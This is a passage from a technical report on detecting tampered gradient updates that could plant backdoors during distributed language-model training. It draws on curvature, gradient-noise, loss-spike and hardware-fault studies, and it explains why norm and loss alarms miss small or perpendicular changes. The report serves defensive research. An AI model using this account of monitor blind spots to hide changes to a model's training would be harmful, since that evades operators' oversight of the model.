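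Flat directions can still exist despite this finding, because the largest eigenvalue describes only the steepest direction. A model can have one eigenvalue of 700 and millions near zero. But the finding is evidence that planting a backdoor can make the ordinary loss landscape look abnormal, and it suggests that sharpness could be a useful warning sign.

It is less clear how useful sharpness would be against tampered updates. Karim and colleagues suggest that the models became sharper because they had to learn both clean and poisoned data. In the example they plot in detail, 10% of the training images were poisoned. Someone who altered gradients directly might not add any poisoned data, so this explanation may not apply. A defender would also need a comparable clean model, because sharpness depends on other training choices as well.

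### Why curvature is hard to monitor

Measuring the largest eigenvalue directly can take hundreds of Hessian products, and some of the fast software used in large runs doesn't support the standard way of computing these products. Kalra and colleagues therefore use critical sharpness, a measure that needs less computation. They find the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss, then divide 2 by it. If that learning rate is 0.02, the critical sharpness is 100. Each measurement after the first takes about five or six forward passes.

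Critical sharpness measures curvature only along the update itself. If someone added to the update a component along which the loss has almost no slope or curvature, the learning rate at which the loss starts to rise would hardly change. Critical sharpness is therefore practical for monitoring stability but poor at detecting changes in flat directions.

Curvature also shifts during training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the largest eigenvalues in language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters started high and fell sharply early on. Later, the curvature depended mainly on gradient noise, and smaller batches led to flatter regions. Kalra and colleagues also found an early fall in critical sharpness in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but it then rose for the rest of training as the learning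 rate came down. A change that had little effect on the loss at one step could have a larger effect later, and a fixed alarm limit on sharpness would soon be out of date.

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, divides each parameter's update by P, a measure of the parameter's recent gradient size. Whether training is stable therefore depends on the rescaled curvature, roughly c/P, rather than on the curvature c. A parameter with a curvature of 0.001 and a P of 0.00001 has a rescaled curvature of 100, the same as a parameter with a curvature of 100 and a P of 1.

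The effect of a weight change on the loss still depends on the original Hessian, but Adam alters which weight change a gradient produces. In the small transformer, Song and colleagues measured how far the weights moved per unit of gradient. With Adam, the average was 2.66 in the flat directions and 0.0004 in the steepest ones, while plain gradient descent gave 0.01 in both. A small component of the gradient can therefore become a large part of the weight change, which gives defenders a reason to record the actual weight change as well as the gradient norm.

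### What has been tested on large language models?

The evidence for the different parts of the argument comes from models of very different sizes.

| Claim | Most relevant test |
|---|---|
| Curvature along the update shifts during training | Language model with 7 billion parameters |
| Rare text can depend on directions that are flat on average | Language model with 7 billion parameters, using approximate curvature |
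| Most directions are nearly flat | Full spectrum of a network with 4,611 parameters |
| Symmetries explain most flat directions | Image classifier with 410,880 parameters |
| Learning continues without the steepest directions | Small networks, including a transformer |
| Backdoored models are sharper on clean data | Image classifiers |
| Tampered gradients could plant a backdoor in flat directions | None of these studies; an extrapolation |

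Researchers could test part of this extrapolation on existing backdoored models. They would subtract a clean model's weights from those of a backdoored model fine-tuned from it, then measure the slope and curvature of the ordinary loss along the difference. With Granziol and Juarev's method, measuring the curvature would take only two gradient computations on each sample of text. The same measurements on untampered fine-tuning runs would provide a baseline. If the loss were steep along the backdoored difference, flat directions could not explain why the validation loss barely moved in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues.

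## How much does the noise of a large run conceal?

A tampered update could also go unnoticed because training is noisy. Gradients differ from one batch to the next, which limits how small a change a defender can detect. The loss also sometimes jumps when nobody has interfered, so operators can learn to ignore visible jumps, including any caused by tampering.

### The gradient noise scale

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes how to compare gradient noise with the true gradient using one number, the simple gradient noise scale:

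noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

Here G is the true gradient, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the gradient's entries. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B, so the squared length of the noise is typically tr(Σ)/B. Dividing that by the squared length of the true gradient gives

noise power / signal power = tr(Σ) / (B · ‖G‖²) = noise scale / B

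where "power" means squared length. If the noise scale is four times the batch size, the ratio is 4 and the noise is twice as long as the true gradient. The logged gradient norm is then about √(1 + 4) = 2.24 times the length of the true gradient. Suppose someone adds a change as long as the true gradient, at right angles to both it and the noise. The norm rises from 2.24 to √6 = 2.45, or by 9.5%. Without noise, the same change would raise the norm by 41%.

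Operators can estimate the noise scale with little extra computation by comparing gradient norms before and after the sites average their gradients. In the two-site example, the sites' squared norms were 0.40 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.30, and the averaged gradient's squared norm was 0.25. Averaging two equal batches halves the noise power, so the drop of 0.05 equals the noise power that remains. Subtracting it from 0.25 leaves 0.20 for the squared norm of the true gradient. The ratio 0.05/0.20 puts the noise scale at a quarter of the combined batch size. One step gives a very rough estimate, so researchers average both quantities over many steps before dividing. If a change to one site's gradient were at right angles to both sites' gradients, the estimate would count it entirely as noise, so an unexplained rise in the noise scale is worth investigating.

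A large noise scale doesn't necessarily make the gradient norm fluctuate much. If a billion parameters had independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, the norm of the noise would vary by only about 0.002% from step to step. Real norms vary far more because the noise is uneven and some batches are unusual.

### Noise in language-model training

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs. The language models had 22 million to 1 billion parameters, and in well-tuned runs the noise scale ended between about 500,000 and 1 million tokens. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss, and the noise scale rose as the loss fell. Raising the learning rate 8- or 16-fold also changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten.

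The table uses a noise scale of 1 million tokens for several batch sizes. *K2-V2* used batches of 9.8 million tokens, and the largest K2-Horizon model used 33.5 million. The third column shows how much the gradient norm rises with a change that is as long as the true gradient and at right angles to everything else. The last column applies the earlier two-site comparison, which could miss a change of up to about 0.8 times the noise in one site's gradient.

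| Batch (tokens) | Noise, relative to true gradient | Rise in norm | Change at one site that could pass, relative to true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 200% | 9.5% | 230% |
| 1 million | 100% | 22% | 110% |
| 9.8 million | 32% | 38% | 36% |
| 33.5 million | 17% | 40% | 20% |

Larger batches make the comparison between sites much more sensitive, but they do little to improve the norm alarm. Even the most sensitive norm rule in the earlier comparison triggered only when the norm rose by 49%. In a run with very large batches, a norm alarm therefore misses changes mainly because its limit is loose and a perpendicular change adds little to the norm, rather than because of gradient noise.

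These figures are extrapolated from fairly small models. A larger model that reaches a lower loss may have a higher noise scale. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) also found that noise in OLMo 2 models grew as the researchers moved the parameters in random directions away from their starting values, without training. A defender should therefore measure the noise throughout a run.

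The noise scale is better known as a way to choose the batch size, though it can be misleading for that purpose. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested it against the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches use the training data less efficiently. They took saved checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained several branches with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each. They looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the smaller batches' losses. That batch size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and leveled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

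The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller than the critical batch size. Even if it were only two orders of magnitude smaller, it would be about 170,000 tokens, and the noise in a 33.5-million-token batch would be only 7% as long as the true gradient. Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale underestimates the critical batch size for language models, but by much less. They defined the critical batch size differently, by how much extra data a larger batch needs to reach the same loss.

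One likely reason for the mismatch is that the theory behind the simple noise scale assumes equal curvature in every direction. The fuller formula is

tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

where H is the Hessian, so noise counts for more in steep directions. As the evidence on flat directions showed, curvature can vary enormously. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models train with Adam or a variant.

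Neither assumption affects the ratio of noise power to signal power, so a defender can still use the simple noise scale to judge how well noise hides a change of a given length. The scale doesn't predict how much harm the change would do, or how much noise there is in any one direction.

### Marin 32B

Marin, a project that develops open-source language models in public, published a retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model that it trained for 192,000 steps. For about 70,000 steps, training went roughly as expected, except that the loss spiked much more often than in an earlier 8-billion-parameter run. The gradient norm was typically around 0.2, and much higher values often came shortly before a loss spike. *K2-Horizon* reports a similar connection in its largest model. The odds of a spike nearly doubled when the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over the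 previous ten steps.

At about step 56,400, Marin's developers lowered the gradient-clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2, close to the typical norm. When spikes continued, they added a limit at about step 72,200 on the length of the optimizer's update, which is the change to the parameters. The software shortened any update whose length was more than 2 standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. They also tried skipping such updates. These measures softened the spikes but never eliminated them.

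A limit of 2 standard deviations is too low for a tampering alarm. Even if update lengths followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of healthy steps, or one in 44, would exceed it.

When the developers shared the loss curve publicly, some people thought the run was doomed and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Many of those consulted said a spike was fine if the model recovered quickly and its overall course didn't change. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to restart an unstable run, but it doesn't protect against backdoors, because a tampered update could cause a brief spike, meet both conditions and still leave a backdoor behind.

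After a spike at around step 80,000, the loss did not return to its previous level. At the time, Marin described the spike as tiny in absolute terms. Skipping the step where it occurred didn't solve the problem. Rebuilding the optimizer's stored averages stabilized training for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned, and switching to the Muon optimizer only delayed them.

An architectural change called QK-Norm, which rescales the query and key vectors, finally eliminated the spikes. The developers kept the weights from step 80,000, added the new component and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss increased at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps (the earlier account gives 6.5 billion tokens).

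Two other problems appeared during the final 32,000 steps, when the developers lowered the learning rate and added higher-quality data. The model did surprisingly badly on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, scoring about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. The developers traced this to test questions accidentally included in the training data.

The copied test questions lacked the calculation tags used in the standard version of the test, and the model came to assign those tags a very low probability. This lowered its score, whereas training on test questions would normally raise it. The model did much better when the prompt left the tags out. After the developers restarted from step 160,000 with different mathematics data and a better shuffle, the score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. This accident resembles a backdoor in that a detail of the prompt's format strongly affected the model's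 behavior. The developers found the problem by evaluating the model and narrowed down the cause by comparing two prompt formats.

The shuffling fault showed up in the training loss instead. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate evaluation text remained stable. The software had been choosing the example for position x in the training order with the formula

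(a·x + b) mod N

where N is the number of examples and a and b are fixed. This uses every example once, but if a is 3, for instance, neighboring positions receive examples that are only three places apart in the original data. Documents stored together often resemble each other, so a batch can contain too much of one kind of text. The developers switched to a Feistel shuffle, which mixes the digits of each position over several rounds, and the shift did not recur.

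An operator watching only the training loss could have mistaken this fault for instability. The fault could also distort the results of tests that add up small deviations over many steps, because a series of similar batches can push the gradient in the same direction for a long time.

### When spikes occur

Operators can learn what to expect from the record of an earlier run, but only if the training settings are similar. In the *K2-V2* run, the vast majority of loss spikes occurred in the first 40% of training, especially in the first 20%. *K2-Horizon* reports a different pattern. The table gives the number of spikes in each model's final training history, and the share of all spikes, including those on discarded branches, that began in the first 40% of the run.

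| K2-Horizon model | Steps | Spikes | Spikes per 100,000 steps | In first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 11 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 20 | 46% |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 37 | 43% |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 9 | 52% |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 40 | 49% |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 30 | 62% |

The developers suspect that the learning rate explains the difference. The rate fell gradually in the K2-V2 run and the 0.9-billion-parameter run, but stayed at its peak in the other K2-Horizon runs. A late spike is therefore more suspicious when the learning rate is falling than when it is constant.

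The 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, but the smaller one had 225 spikes and the larger one had 30. Unusual text alone can't explain the difference. The larger model also had a different architecture, including a new attention design intended partly to improve stability.

Experiments on smaller models likewise point to the model and optimizer as the source of loss spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used high learning rates to cause spikes. Skipping the batches that triggered them and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spikes. Adding learnable scale factors to the model's normalization layers greatly reduced them.

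*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces spikes in a 10-million-parameter model to the optimizer's running average of squared gradients. The average shrank steadily before each spike, and a smaller average makes Adam's updates larger for a given gradient. Making the average respond faster to new gradients reduced the number of spikes.

A run can also look healthy while a fault is growing. Chen and colleagues trained two 404-million-parameter models whose losses were nearly identical for most of training, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to rise and never recovered. In similar failures, rounding error in the model's final layer grew by orders of magnitude before the loss diverged. To detect that error, an operator would have had to compare the layer's normal output with a more precise calculation.

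### Heavy tails and false alarms

If the loss followed a bell curve around its recent level, it would rise more than 5 standard deviations above that level on about 0.00003% of steps. A run of 192,000 steps, the length of Marin 32B, would then have an average of 0.06 such spikes. The first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run was only slightly longer, but its final history includes 83 spikes above the equivalent limit.

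The loss therefore has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than a bell curve predicts. Half of those 83 spikes lasted four steps or fewer, but the median spike peaked at about 17 times the usual fluctuation and the largest at about 950 times. Raising the alarm limit from 5 to 17 times the usual fluctuation of 0.012 would remove only about half of the alarms, and it would let the loss rise by about 0.2 without a warning.

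Gradient noise has heavy tails too, and they are heavier in some parts of a model than in others. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated a tail index for each type of weight matrix in a 287-million-parameter language model. In the family of distributions used for the estimate, an index of 2 gives a bell curve, and a lower index means more extreme values. The index was near 2 for the attention matrices but only about 1.2 for the matrices at the output of each feed-forward layer.

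For an index α below 2, the chance of exceeding a large value x falls roughly as x to the power of −α. With an index of 1.2, doubling an alarm limit removes only a little over half of the false alarms. For a bell curve, doubling the limit from 3 to 6 standard deviations reduces false alarms more than a millionfold.

This could seriously complicate monitoring each layer separately. With bell-curve noise, raising the limit from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations offset the extra false alarms from monitoring 122 curves. If the layer norms had a tail index of 1.2, the limit would have to rise about 55-fold. The researchers measured individual gradient entries rather than layer norms over time, so the 55-fold figure is only an illustration. But it is a good reason to set each layer's limit from its own history and to replace the bell-curve calculation with a count of actual false alarms.

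Frequent false alarms also affect how operators respond to spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* describes spikes as difficult to eliminate completely and reports an automated response to them. The K2-Horizon developers usually resumed from the latest checkpoint. In the first phase of the largest model's training, 69% of all spikes were on branches that the developers discarded. They resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times.

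Returning to a checkpoint removes any tampered update applied after it, but it can also destroy the evidence if the operator doesn't keep the abandoned branch. The K2-Horizon developers kept their logs, so they could count these spikes.

If one tampered step caused a spike that looked like the 83 others, an investigator who picked a spike at random would have about a 1% chance of choosing the right one. Checking all 84 could still be practical, because repeating the step just before each spike would take about 0.04% of the computation in that phase, plus the work of restoring the right model state. This check would miss a tampered update that caused no spike, so a defender should also check some ordinary steps at random.

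### Reducing the cover

Larger batches are the most direct way to reduce gradient noise. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise if the variance is finite. Merrill and colleagues did this in stages while training a 1-billion-parameter model, raising the batch from 1,024 documents to 4,096. The final loss was slightly lower than with small batches throughout, and training took 43% fewer steps. Developers may still prefer smaller batches. The *K2-V2* developers had limited data and chose a batch size to get the lowest loss from it, rather than to finish in the fewest steps.

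Heavy-tailed noise could weaken the benefit of larger batches in some layers. If the tail index were 1.2 at every batch size, a batch 100 times as large would reduce the typical noise only about twofold, compared with tenfold for a bell curve. The tails probably become lighter in very large batches, but a defender should measure this.

More stable architectures reduce false alarms, as QK-Norm did for Marin. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports five test runs of a 156-billion-parameter model, each on 419 billion tokens. No clipping occurred in these runs after the initial warmup. In the runs near the predicted best settings, the gradient norm stayed below half the clipping limit.

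A stable run helps a defender only if the operator sets an alarm just above the run's normal range of gradient norms. Clipping alone is not enough, because with the norm below half the limit, a tampered gradient could be twice as long as normal and still avoid being clipped. Such an alarm is practical in a calm run, but it would have gone off constantly during Marin's first 80,000 steps.

Gradient noise is also reproducible if the operator knows which text went into a batch, because the weights, the text and any random settings used in that step determine the gradient, apart from small rounding differences. Suppose a site's noise is 24% as long as the true gradient, as it would be for half of a 33.5-million-token batch in the table above, and someone adds a change 5% as long as the true gradient. The two-site comparison would miss the change. If the operator repeats the site's computation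 on trusted hardware, the repeated gradient contains the same noise, so subtracting it from the site's gradient leaves the change and the rounding differences.

To do this, the operator needs an accurate record of the data order and the exact weights from just before the step. Both of Marin's shuffles can provide the data order, because the software can calculate which example belongs at any position without storing the whole order. Checkpoints are usually many steps apart, and replaying the steps in between may not reproduce the exact weights. When the *K2-Horizon* developers replayed the steps around 199,538, the spikes began at slightly different steps, and one replay didn't spike there. A defender who plans to check particular steps should therefore save the model's state immediately before them, and keep the choice of steps secret from the sites.

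## What do accidental hardware errors show about silent changes?

Repeating a site's computation on trusted hardware exposes any change to its gradient, whether deliberate or accidental. Researchers have made many such comparisons with machines that suffer from silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault produces a wrong result without any error signal. These faults provide a natural experiment because they alter real gradients during training, and repeating the run on healthy hardware shows what the loss and weights would have been without them.

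The faults are rare on any one processor but happen regularly in large runs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked calculations as they ran in ByteDance's training jobs and found 18 incidents in 35 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that do most of the calculations in training). At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Most of the incidents didn't set off any of the training software's own alarms, such as the one for results that aren't valid numbers. But one incident, in a job with around 10,000 GPUs, caused obvious spikes in the loss and the gradient norm.

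### Fifteen faulty machines with healthy twins

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines, or nodes, that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy node, and ran the same training on both. Their software fixed the order of every operation, so all healthy nodes produced identical results. Any difference on a faulty node therefore had to come from its hardware.

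To study individual calculations, the researchers replaced each wrong result with the healthy node's result before the next calculation began. On Node 11, about 3% of the attention layers' output values were wrong. On Node 15, fewer than one value in a trillion was wrong, and three nodes made no errors in this test. The errors came in bursts, and some were huge. In the worst case on Node 10, the wrong attention values were off by an average of about 1,100 times the correct value.

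Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and reset the faulty node's weights to the correct ones after every step. They measured the error in that node's gradient relative to the length of the correct gradient. The largest error on any node at any step was 5.1%, and the median node's largest error was 0.8%.

Even the largest error could change the gradient norm by at most 5.1%, too little to trigger the most sensitive norm alarm in the earlier comparison.

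Finally, the researchers let the faulty nodes train for 2,500 steps without correction. The loss curves were nearly identical to the healthy node's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy node's. Node 13 made no errors for the first 450 steps, and its weights matched exactly until they, too, quickly began to drift.

Most nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues therefore attribute the drift rate mainly to the shape of the loss surface. In their account, an error only moves training onto a slightly different path, and the shape of the surface then makes that path diverge further from the original.

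For example, if the distance between two runs grew by 5% per step, an error 1,000 times smaller than another would take only about 142 more steps to cause the same drift. The size of the original error would therefore hardly matter after a few hundred steps.

The researchers suggest that the models were heading for different minima with similar losses. But the runs covered only 2,500 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000, so they don't show where the models would have ended up.

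### Changed answers after fine-tuning

Models with different weights can still behave the same, so Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. For each of the 90 combinations of node and task, they counted how many test answers differed from those of the model trained on healthy hardware. As a baseline, they repeated the fine-tuning on healthy hardware with the training data in a different order.

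| Task | Accuracy on healthy hardware | Answers changed by reshuffling | Most answers changed on a faulty node* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

*Leaving out two models that failed completely.

In 28 of the 90 cases, the faulty node produced exactly the same answers as the healthy one. In another 60 cases, some answers changed but accuracy stayed close to normal. Reshuffling the data changed more answers than the hardware errors did in 54 of those 60 cases, and the six exceptions were all on ScienceQA.

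The other two models, both from Node 6, scored zero on CosmosQA and RACE. On CosmosQA, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning and the model had no time to recover. Spikes in the middle of fine-tuning on other nodes did little lasting harm. An operator watching the loss would have seen the CosmosQA failure, so it was not a silent change.

### Training settings that make faults visible

The same kind of hardware can cause visible trouble in one run and none in another. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained a smaller model for 5,000 steps on 12 faulty nodes. They counted a node as worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy node's. That gap, about 0.013, is close to the usual fluctuation in the K2-Horizon run.

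With stable settings, none of the 12 nodes was worse, and the largest gap was 0.17%. With a learning rate ten times higher, five nodes did worse and training on one node diverged. With the original learning rate but a slower-moving average of squared gradients in the optimizer, six did worse.

The stage of training also mattered. When the researchers repeated the high-learning-rate run from a healthy checkpoint saved after warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises, none of the nodes did worse. These results suggest that stable training, which reduces false alarms, also leaves less trace of corruption in the loss.

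### Faults injected on purpose

Faulty machines are scarce, and researchers can't choose where the hardware errors occur. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) instead flipped bits during matrix multiplications on a healthy GPU. They fixed all the random settings, so any difference in the weights from a clean run came from an injected fault.

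A computer stores each of these numbers as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a set of digits. In a 60-million-parameter model, only bit flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. The researchers then tested eight bits, seven of them in the exponent, in each of 15 matrix-multiplication routines, injecting faults in about one training step in ten. Faults in every routine changed the model's weights, but for most bits the loss stayed close to that of a clean run. A larger change in the weights did not reliably mean a higher loss.

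Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did the most damage. Some raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, which any norm alarm would catch. In a few runs the norm became infinite. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the norm, which is zero when the norm is infinite. The whole batch therefore contributed nothing, and the optimizer moved the weights using only stored information from earlier gradients. In a data-parallel run, one faulty machine could waste every machine's work for that step.

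The harm from a fault depended heavily on how often it occurred. For one damaging fault, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 when the fault occurred at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten, and 4.33 at one step in a hundred. At one step in a thousand, the loss was 4.30, the same as in clean runs.

In a longer test of 10,000 steps, the researchers injected the most damaging faults about once every 100 steps, with each fault lasting one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the model with 60 million parameters, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the one with 350 million, and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the one with 1.3 billion. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Faults are far rarer in real clusters, so these results are a stress test rather than a forecast.

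Altenbernd and colleagues also built a detector that flags sudden changes in the size of the optimizer's update and repeats the flagged steps. It becomes more sensitive when the gradient norm jumps. In the longer test, it returned the loss to its clean value and slowed training by about 1%. They designed it to ignore faults that don't harm the loss, which is sensible for hardware errors but could cause it to miss a backdoor.

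### Faults that fade and faults that last

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate the largest rise in loss during a run from the rise that remains at the end, and compare both with the differences between repeated clean runs. In one 135-million-parameter model, the loss of clean runs differed by up to 0.0093 at any one step but by no more than 0.0005 at the end.

The researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in one layer, at 1% of training steps. The effect depended on which part of the layer they corrupted. Queries and keys set how much each token draws on the others, and the attention layer combines the tokens' "values" in those proportions. Corrupting the values caused large spikes in the loss, which mostly faded. Corrupting the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end.

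Xia and colleagues attribute this to how attention works. The proportions add up to one, so even badly corrupted queries and keys can't make the layer's output very large. But they make the model attend to the wrong tokens, which biases later updates. The runs were only 813 and 952 steps long, so "lasting" here means hundreds of steps.

Spike size is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and an investigator who reran only the steps before spikes would tend to miss the query and key faults.

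The researchers also compared several defenses on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives results for the larger model, with 813 faults over about as many steps. The last two columns are for the small faults.

| Defense | Final rise in loss, 10 values per fault | Final rise, 100,000 values per fault | Distance between weights | Same top prediction as clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
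| None | 0.0172 | Training failed | 0.69% | 94.2% |
| Loss-spike check | 0.0172 | 0.115 | 0.69% | 94.4% |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 0.0108 | 0.0054 | 0.51% | 95.0% |
| TrainSDC | −0.00004 | 0.0006 | 0.03% | 99.1% |

Checking for loss spikes made no difference to the final loss when the faults were small. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector left a larger gap after small faults than after large ones, presumably because it caught more of the large ones. Without a clean twin to compare against, an operator would have had trouble noticing a rise of 0.0172, which is only slightly more than the usual fluctuation in the K2-Horizon run.

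TrainSDC computes the queries and keys twice, checks for abnormal growth in the signals that pass between layers, and rescales the gradients. Rescaling did the most to limit damage from small faults. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same amount afterward. Until that division, the gradients have larger exponents, so a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. Rescaling helps against random bit flips, but it would not stop an attacker who can write any number they like.

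### Normal loss with weaker test scores

Accidental corruption can reduce a model's abilities even when the loss looks normal. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and reproduced the resulting errors in 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs finished with a perplexity within 1% of the clean value. A 1% change in perplexity is a change of about 0.01 in the loss, and clean runs also varied by up to that much.

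In some runs, which the researchers call "gradual drift", the loss looked the same as in the clean run while the weights moved away from the clean run's weights. Models from these runs scored measurably lower on two language tests. Ma and colleagues found little or no drop in accuracy in most of their fine-tuned models, so silent drift can lower scores but doesn't always do so.

The two studies also differ on how frequent errors must be to cause drift. In the simulated runs, the weights stayed close to the clean ones when faults occurred at up to 0.5% of steps, and drifted steadily only at 1% or more. Among the real faulty nodes, even very rare errors were enough to start drift. The shape of the loss surface may therefore explain the rate of drift better in one setting than in another.

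Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the weight gradients, the numbers that sites exchange, had little effect on perplexity. They attribute this to the optimizer's averaging over steps and to the averaging across 16 GPUs, which cuts one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Both kinds of averaging would also weaken other errors once those errors reached the weight gradients, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Both also protect less well against an attacker who controls one of two sites and pushes in the same direction at every step.

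### Honest runs that drift apart

Weight drift is evidence of corruption only if two uncorrupted runs would have matched. In ordinary training, such runs often differ because rounding errors depend on the order in which computers add numbers.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, measured this effect at ByteDance. Changing only the layout of the network between GPUs shifted the loss. Moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs shifted it more than a faulty GPU did. On faulty GPUs, errors in the model's intermediate results appeared well before any difference in the loss.

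The remedy is to keep the order of operations the same in every run, as Ma and colleagues did. According to Zheng and colleagues, this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% in ByteDance's production runs. A machine may still be faulty after one matching run, because many faults are intermittent. In one investigation, engineers ran the same job ten times from the same checkpoint. Six runs had loss spikes, at different steps, while others ran normally.

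The way engineers find faulty hardware also affects which faults appear in the evidence. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 13 were found because they disrupted live training, so the sample over-represents conspicuous faults. The 15 nodes that Ma and colleagues used had failed hardware tests, so that sample depends less on whether a fault disturbs the loss.

### From accidents to deliberate changes

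These experiments show that two runs can have nearly identical loss curves but different weights, so a normal loss curve does not guarantee that the weights are correct. This happened without anyone trying to hide the faults.

None of these studies tested for a backdoor, so they don't show that someone could use the same drift to plant one. The hardware errors weren't directed at a particular result. If the loss surface drove most of the drift, a small change to training could easily produce a different model, but it would be hard to control which one. Most of the changes in the models' answers were also no larger than the changes from reshuffling the data.

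A harmless accidental error of 5% is weak evidence that a deliberate change of 5% would also be harmless. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a random error has very little effect in any one chosen direction. A deliberate change of the same length, pointed in that direction, would have about 90,000 times as much effect. Over 2,500 steps, a constant push would also build up 50 times as much as random errors, making the total difference in that direction about 4.5 million-fold. These figures are only a rough guide because real hardware errors are not completely random; the same circuit tends to fail in the same way.

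A defender also can't use the amount of drift to judge how serious a change was. A tiny rounding difference and a deliberate alteration could both leave the weights far from those of an otherwise identical clean run. Comparing the two runs at the step where the error occurs is more informative, because they still start that step from the same weights.

Checks that use less compute than full recomputation may miss such errors. Ma and colleagues added checksums to matrix multiplications, comparing each result's row totals with a quick second calculation of those totals. The checksums flagged errors frequently on only one of the faulty nodes. They have to allow a margin for ordinary rounding, and many of the hardware errors were small enough to fall within that margin. The researchers concluded that full recomputation may be the best way to detect these errors reliably, for example by using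 a spare copy of the model to repeat one machine's work at each step.

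## Which checks see what the two curves miss?

Repeating every site's computation would double the work of training. Operators need to recompute less if they first make sure that nobody can change a message between sites undetected.

### Protecting the links

Message authentication detects changes to a message in transit, using a secret key that the sending and receiving machines share. The sender uses the key and the message to compute a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If someone changes even one bit of the gradient on the way, the tags no longer match and the receiver rejects the message. An intruder without the key would have to guess the new tag, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit tag correctly is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The tag adds 16 bytes to each message, or 0.0016% for a message of one megabyte.

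The test detects small changes as reliably as large ones, so tampering can't pass as gradient noise. Ordinary network error checks are much weaker. Ma and colleagues relied on parity checks or error-correcting codes to rule out network errors in their experiments with faulty machines. These codes catch accidental errors, but they use no secret key, so someone who alters a message can recompute the code to match.

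Encryption hides the gradient's contents but doesn't always prevent changes. With some ciphers, flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. Operators should therefore use authenticated encryption, which adds a tag that lets the receiver detect changes. The tag should also cover the step number and the identities of the sender and receiver. Otherwise, an intruder could record a valid message and deliver it again at a later step.

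Machines usually add gradients together as they pass them on, so every hop needs its own protection. Suppose three sites hold the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for one parameter. Site A sends 0.6 to site B, which adds 0.2 and sends 0.8 to site C. A's tag covers only 0.6, so C can't use it to check 0.8. B has to verify A's message and then compute a new tag for the sum. If one hop lacks protection, an intruder can alter the sum there, and every later machine will attach a valid tag to the wrong total.

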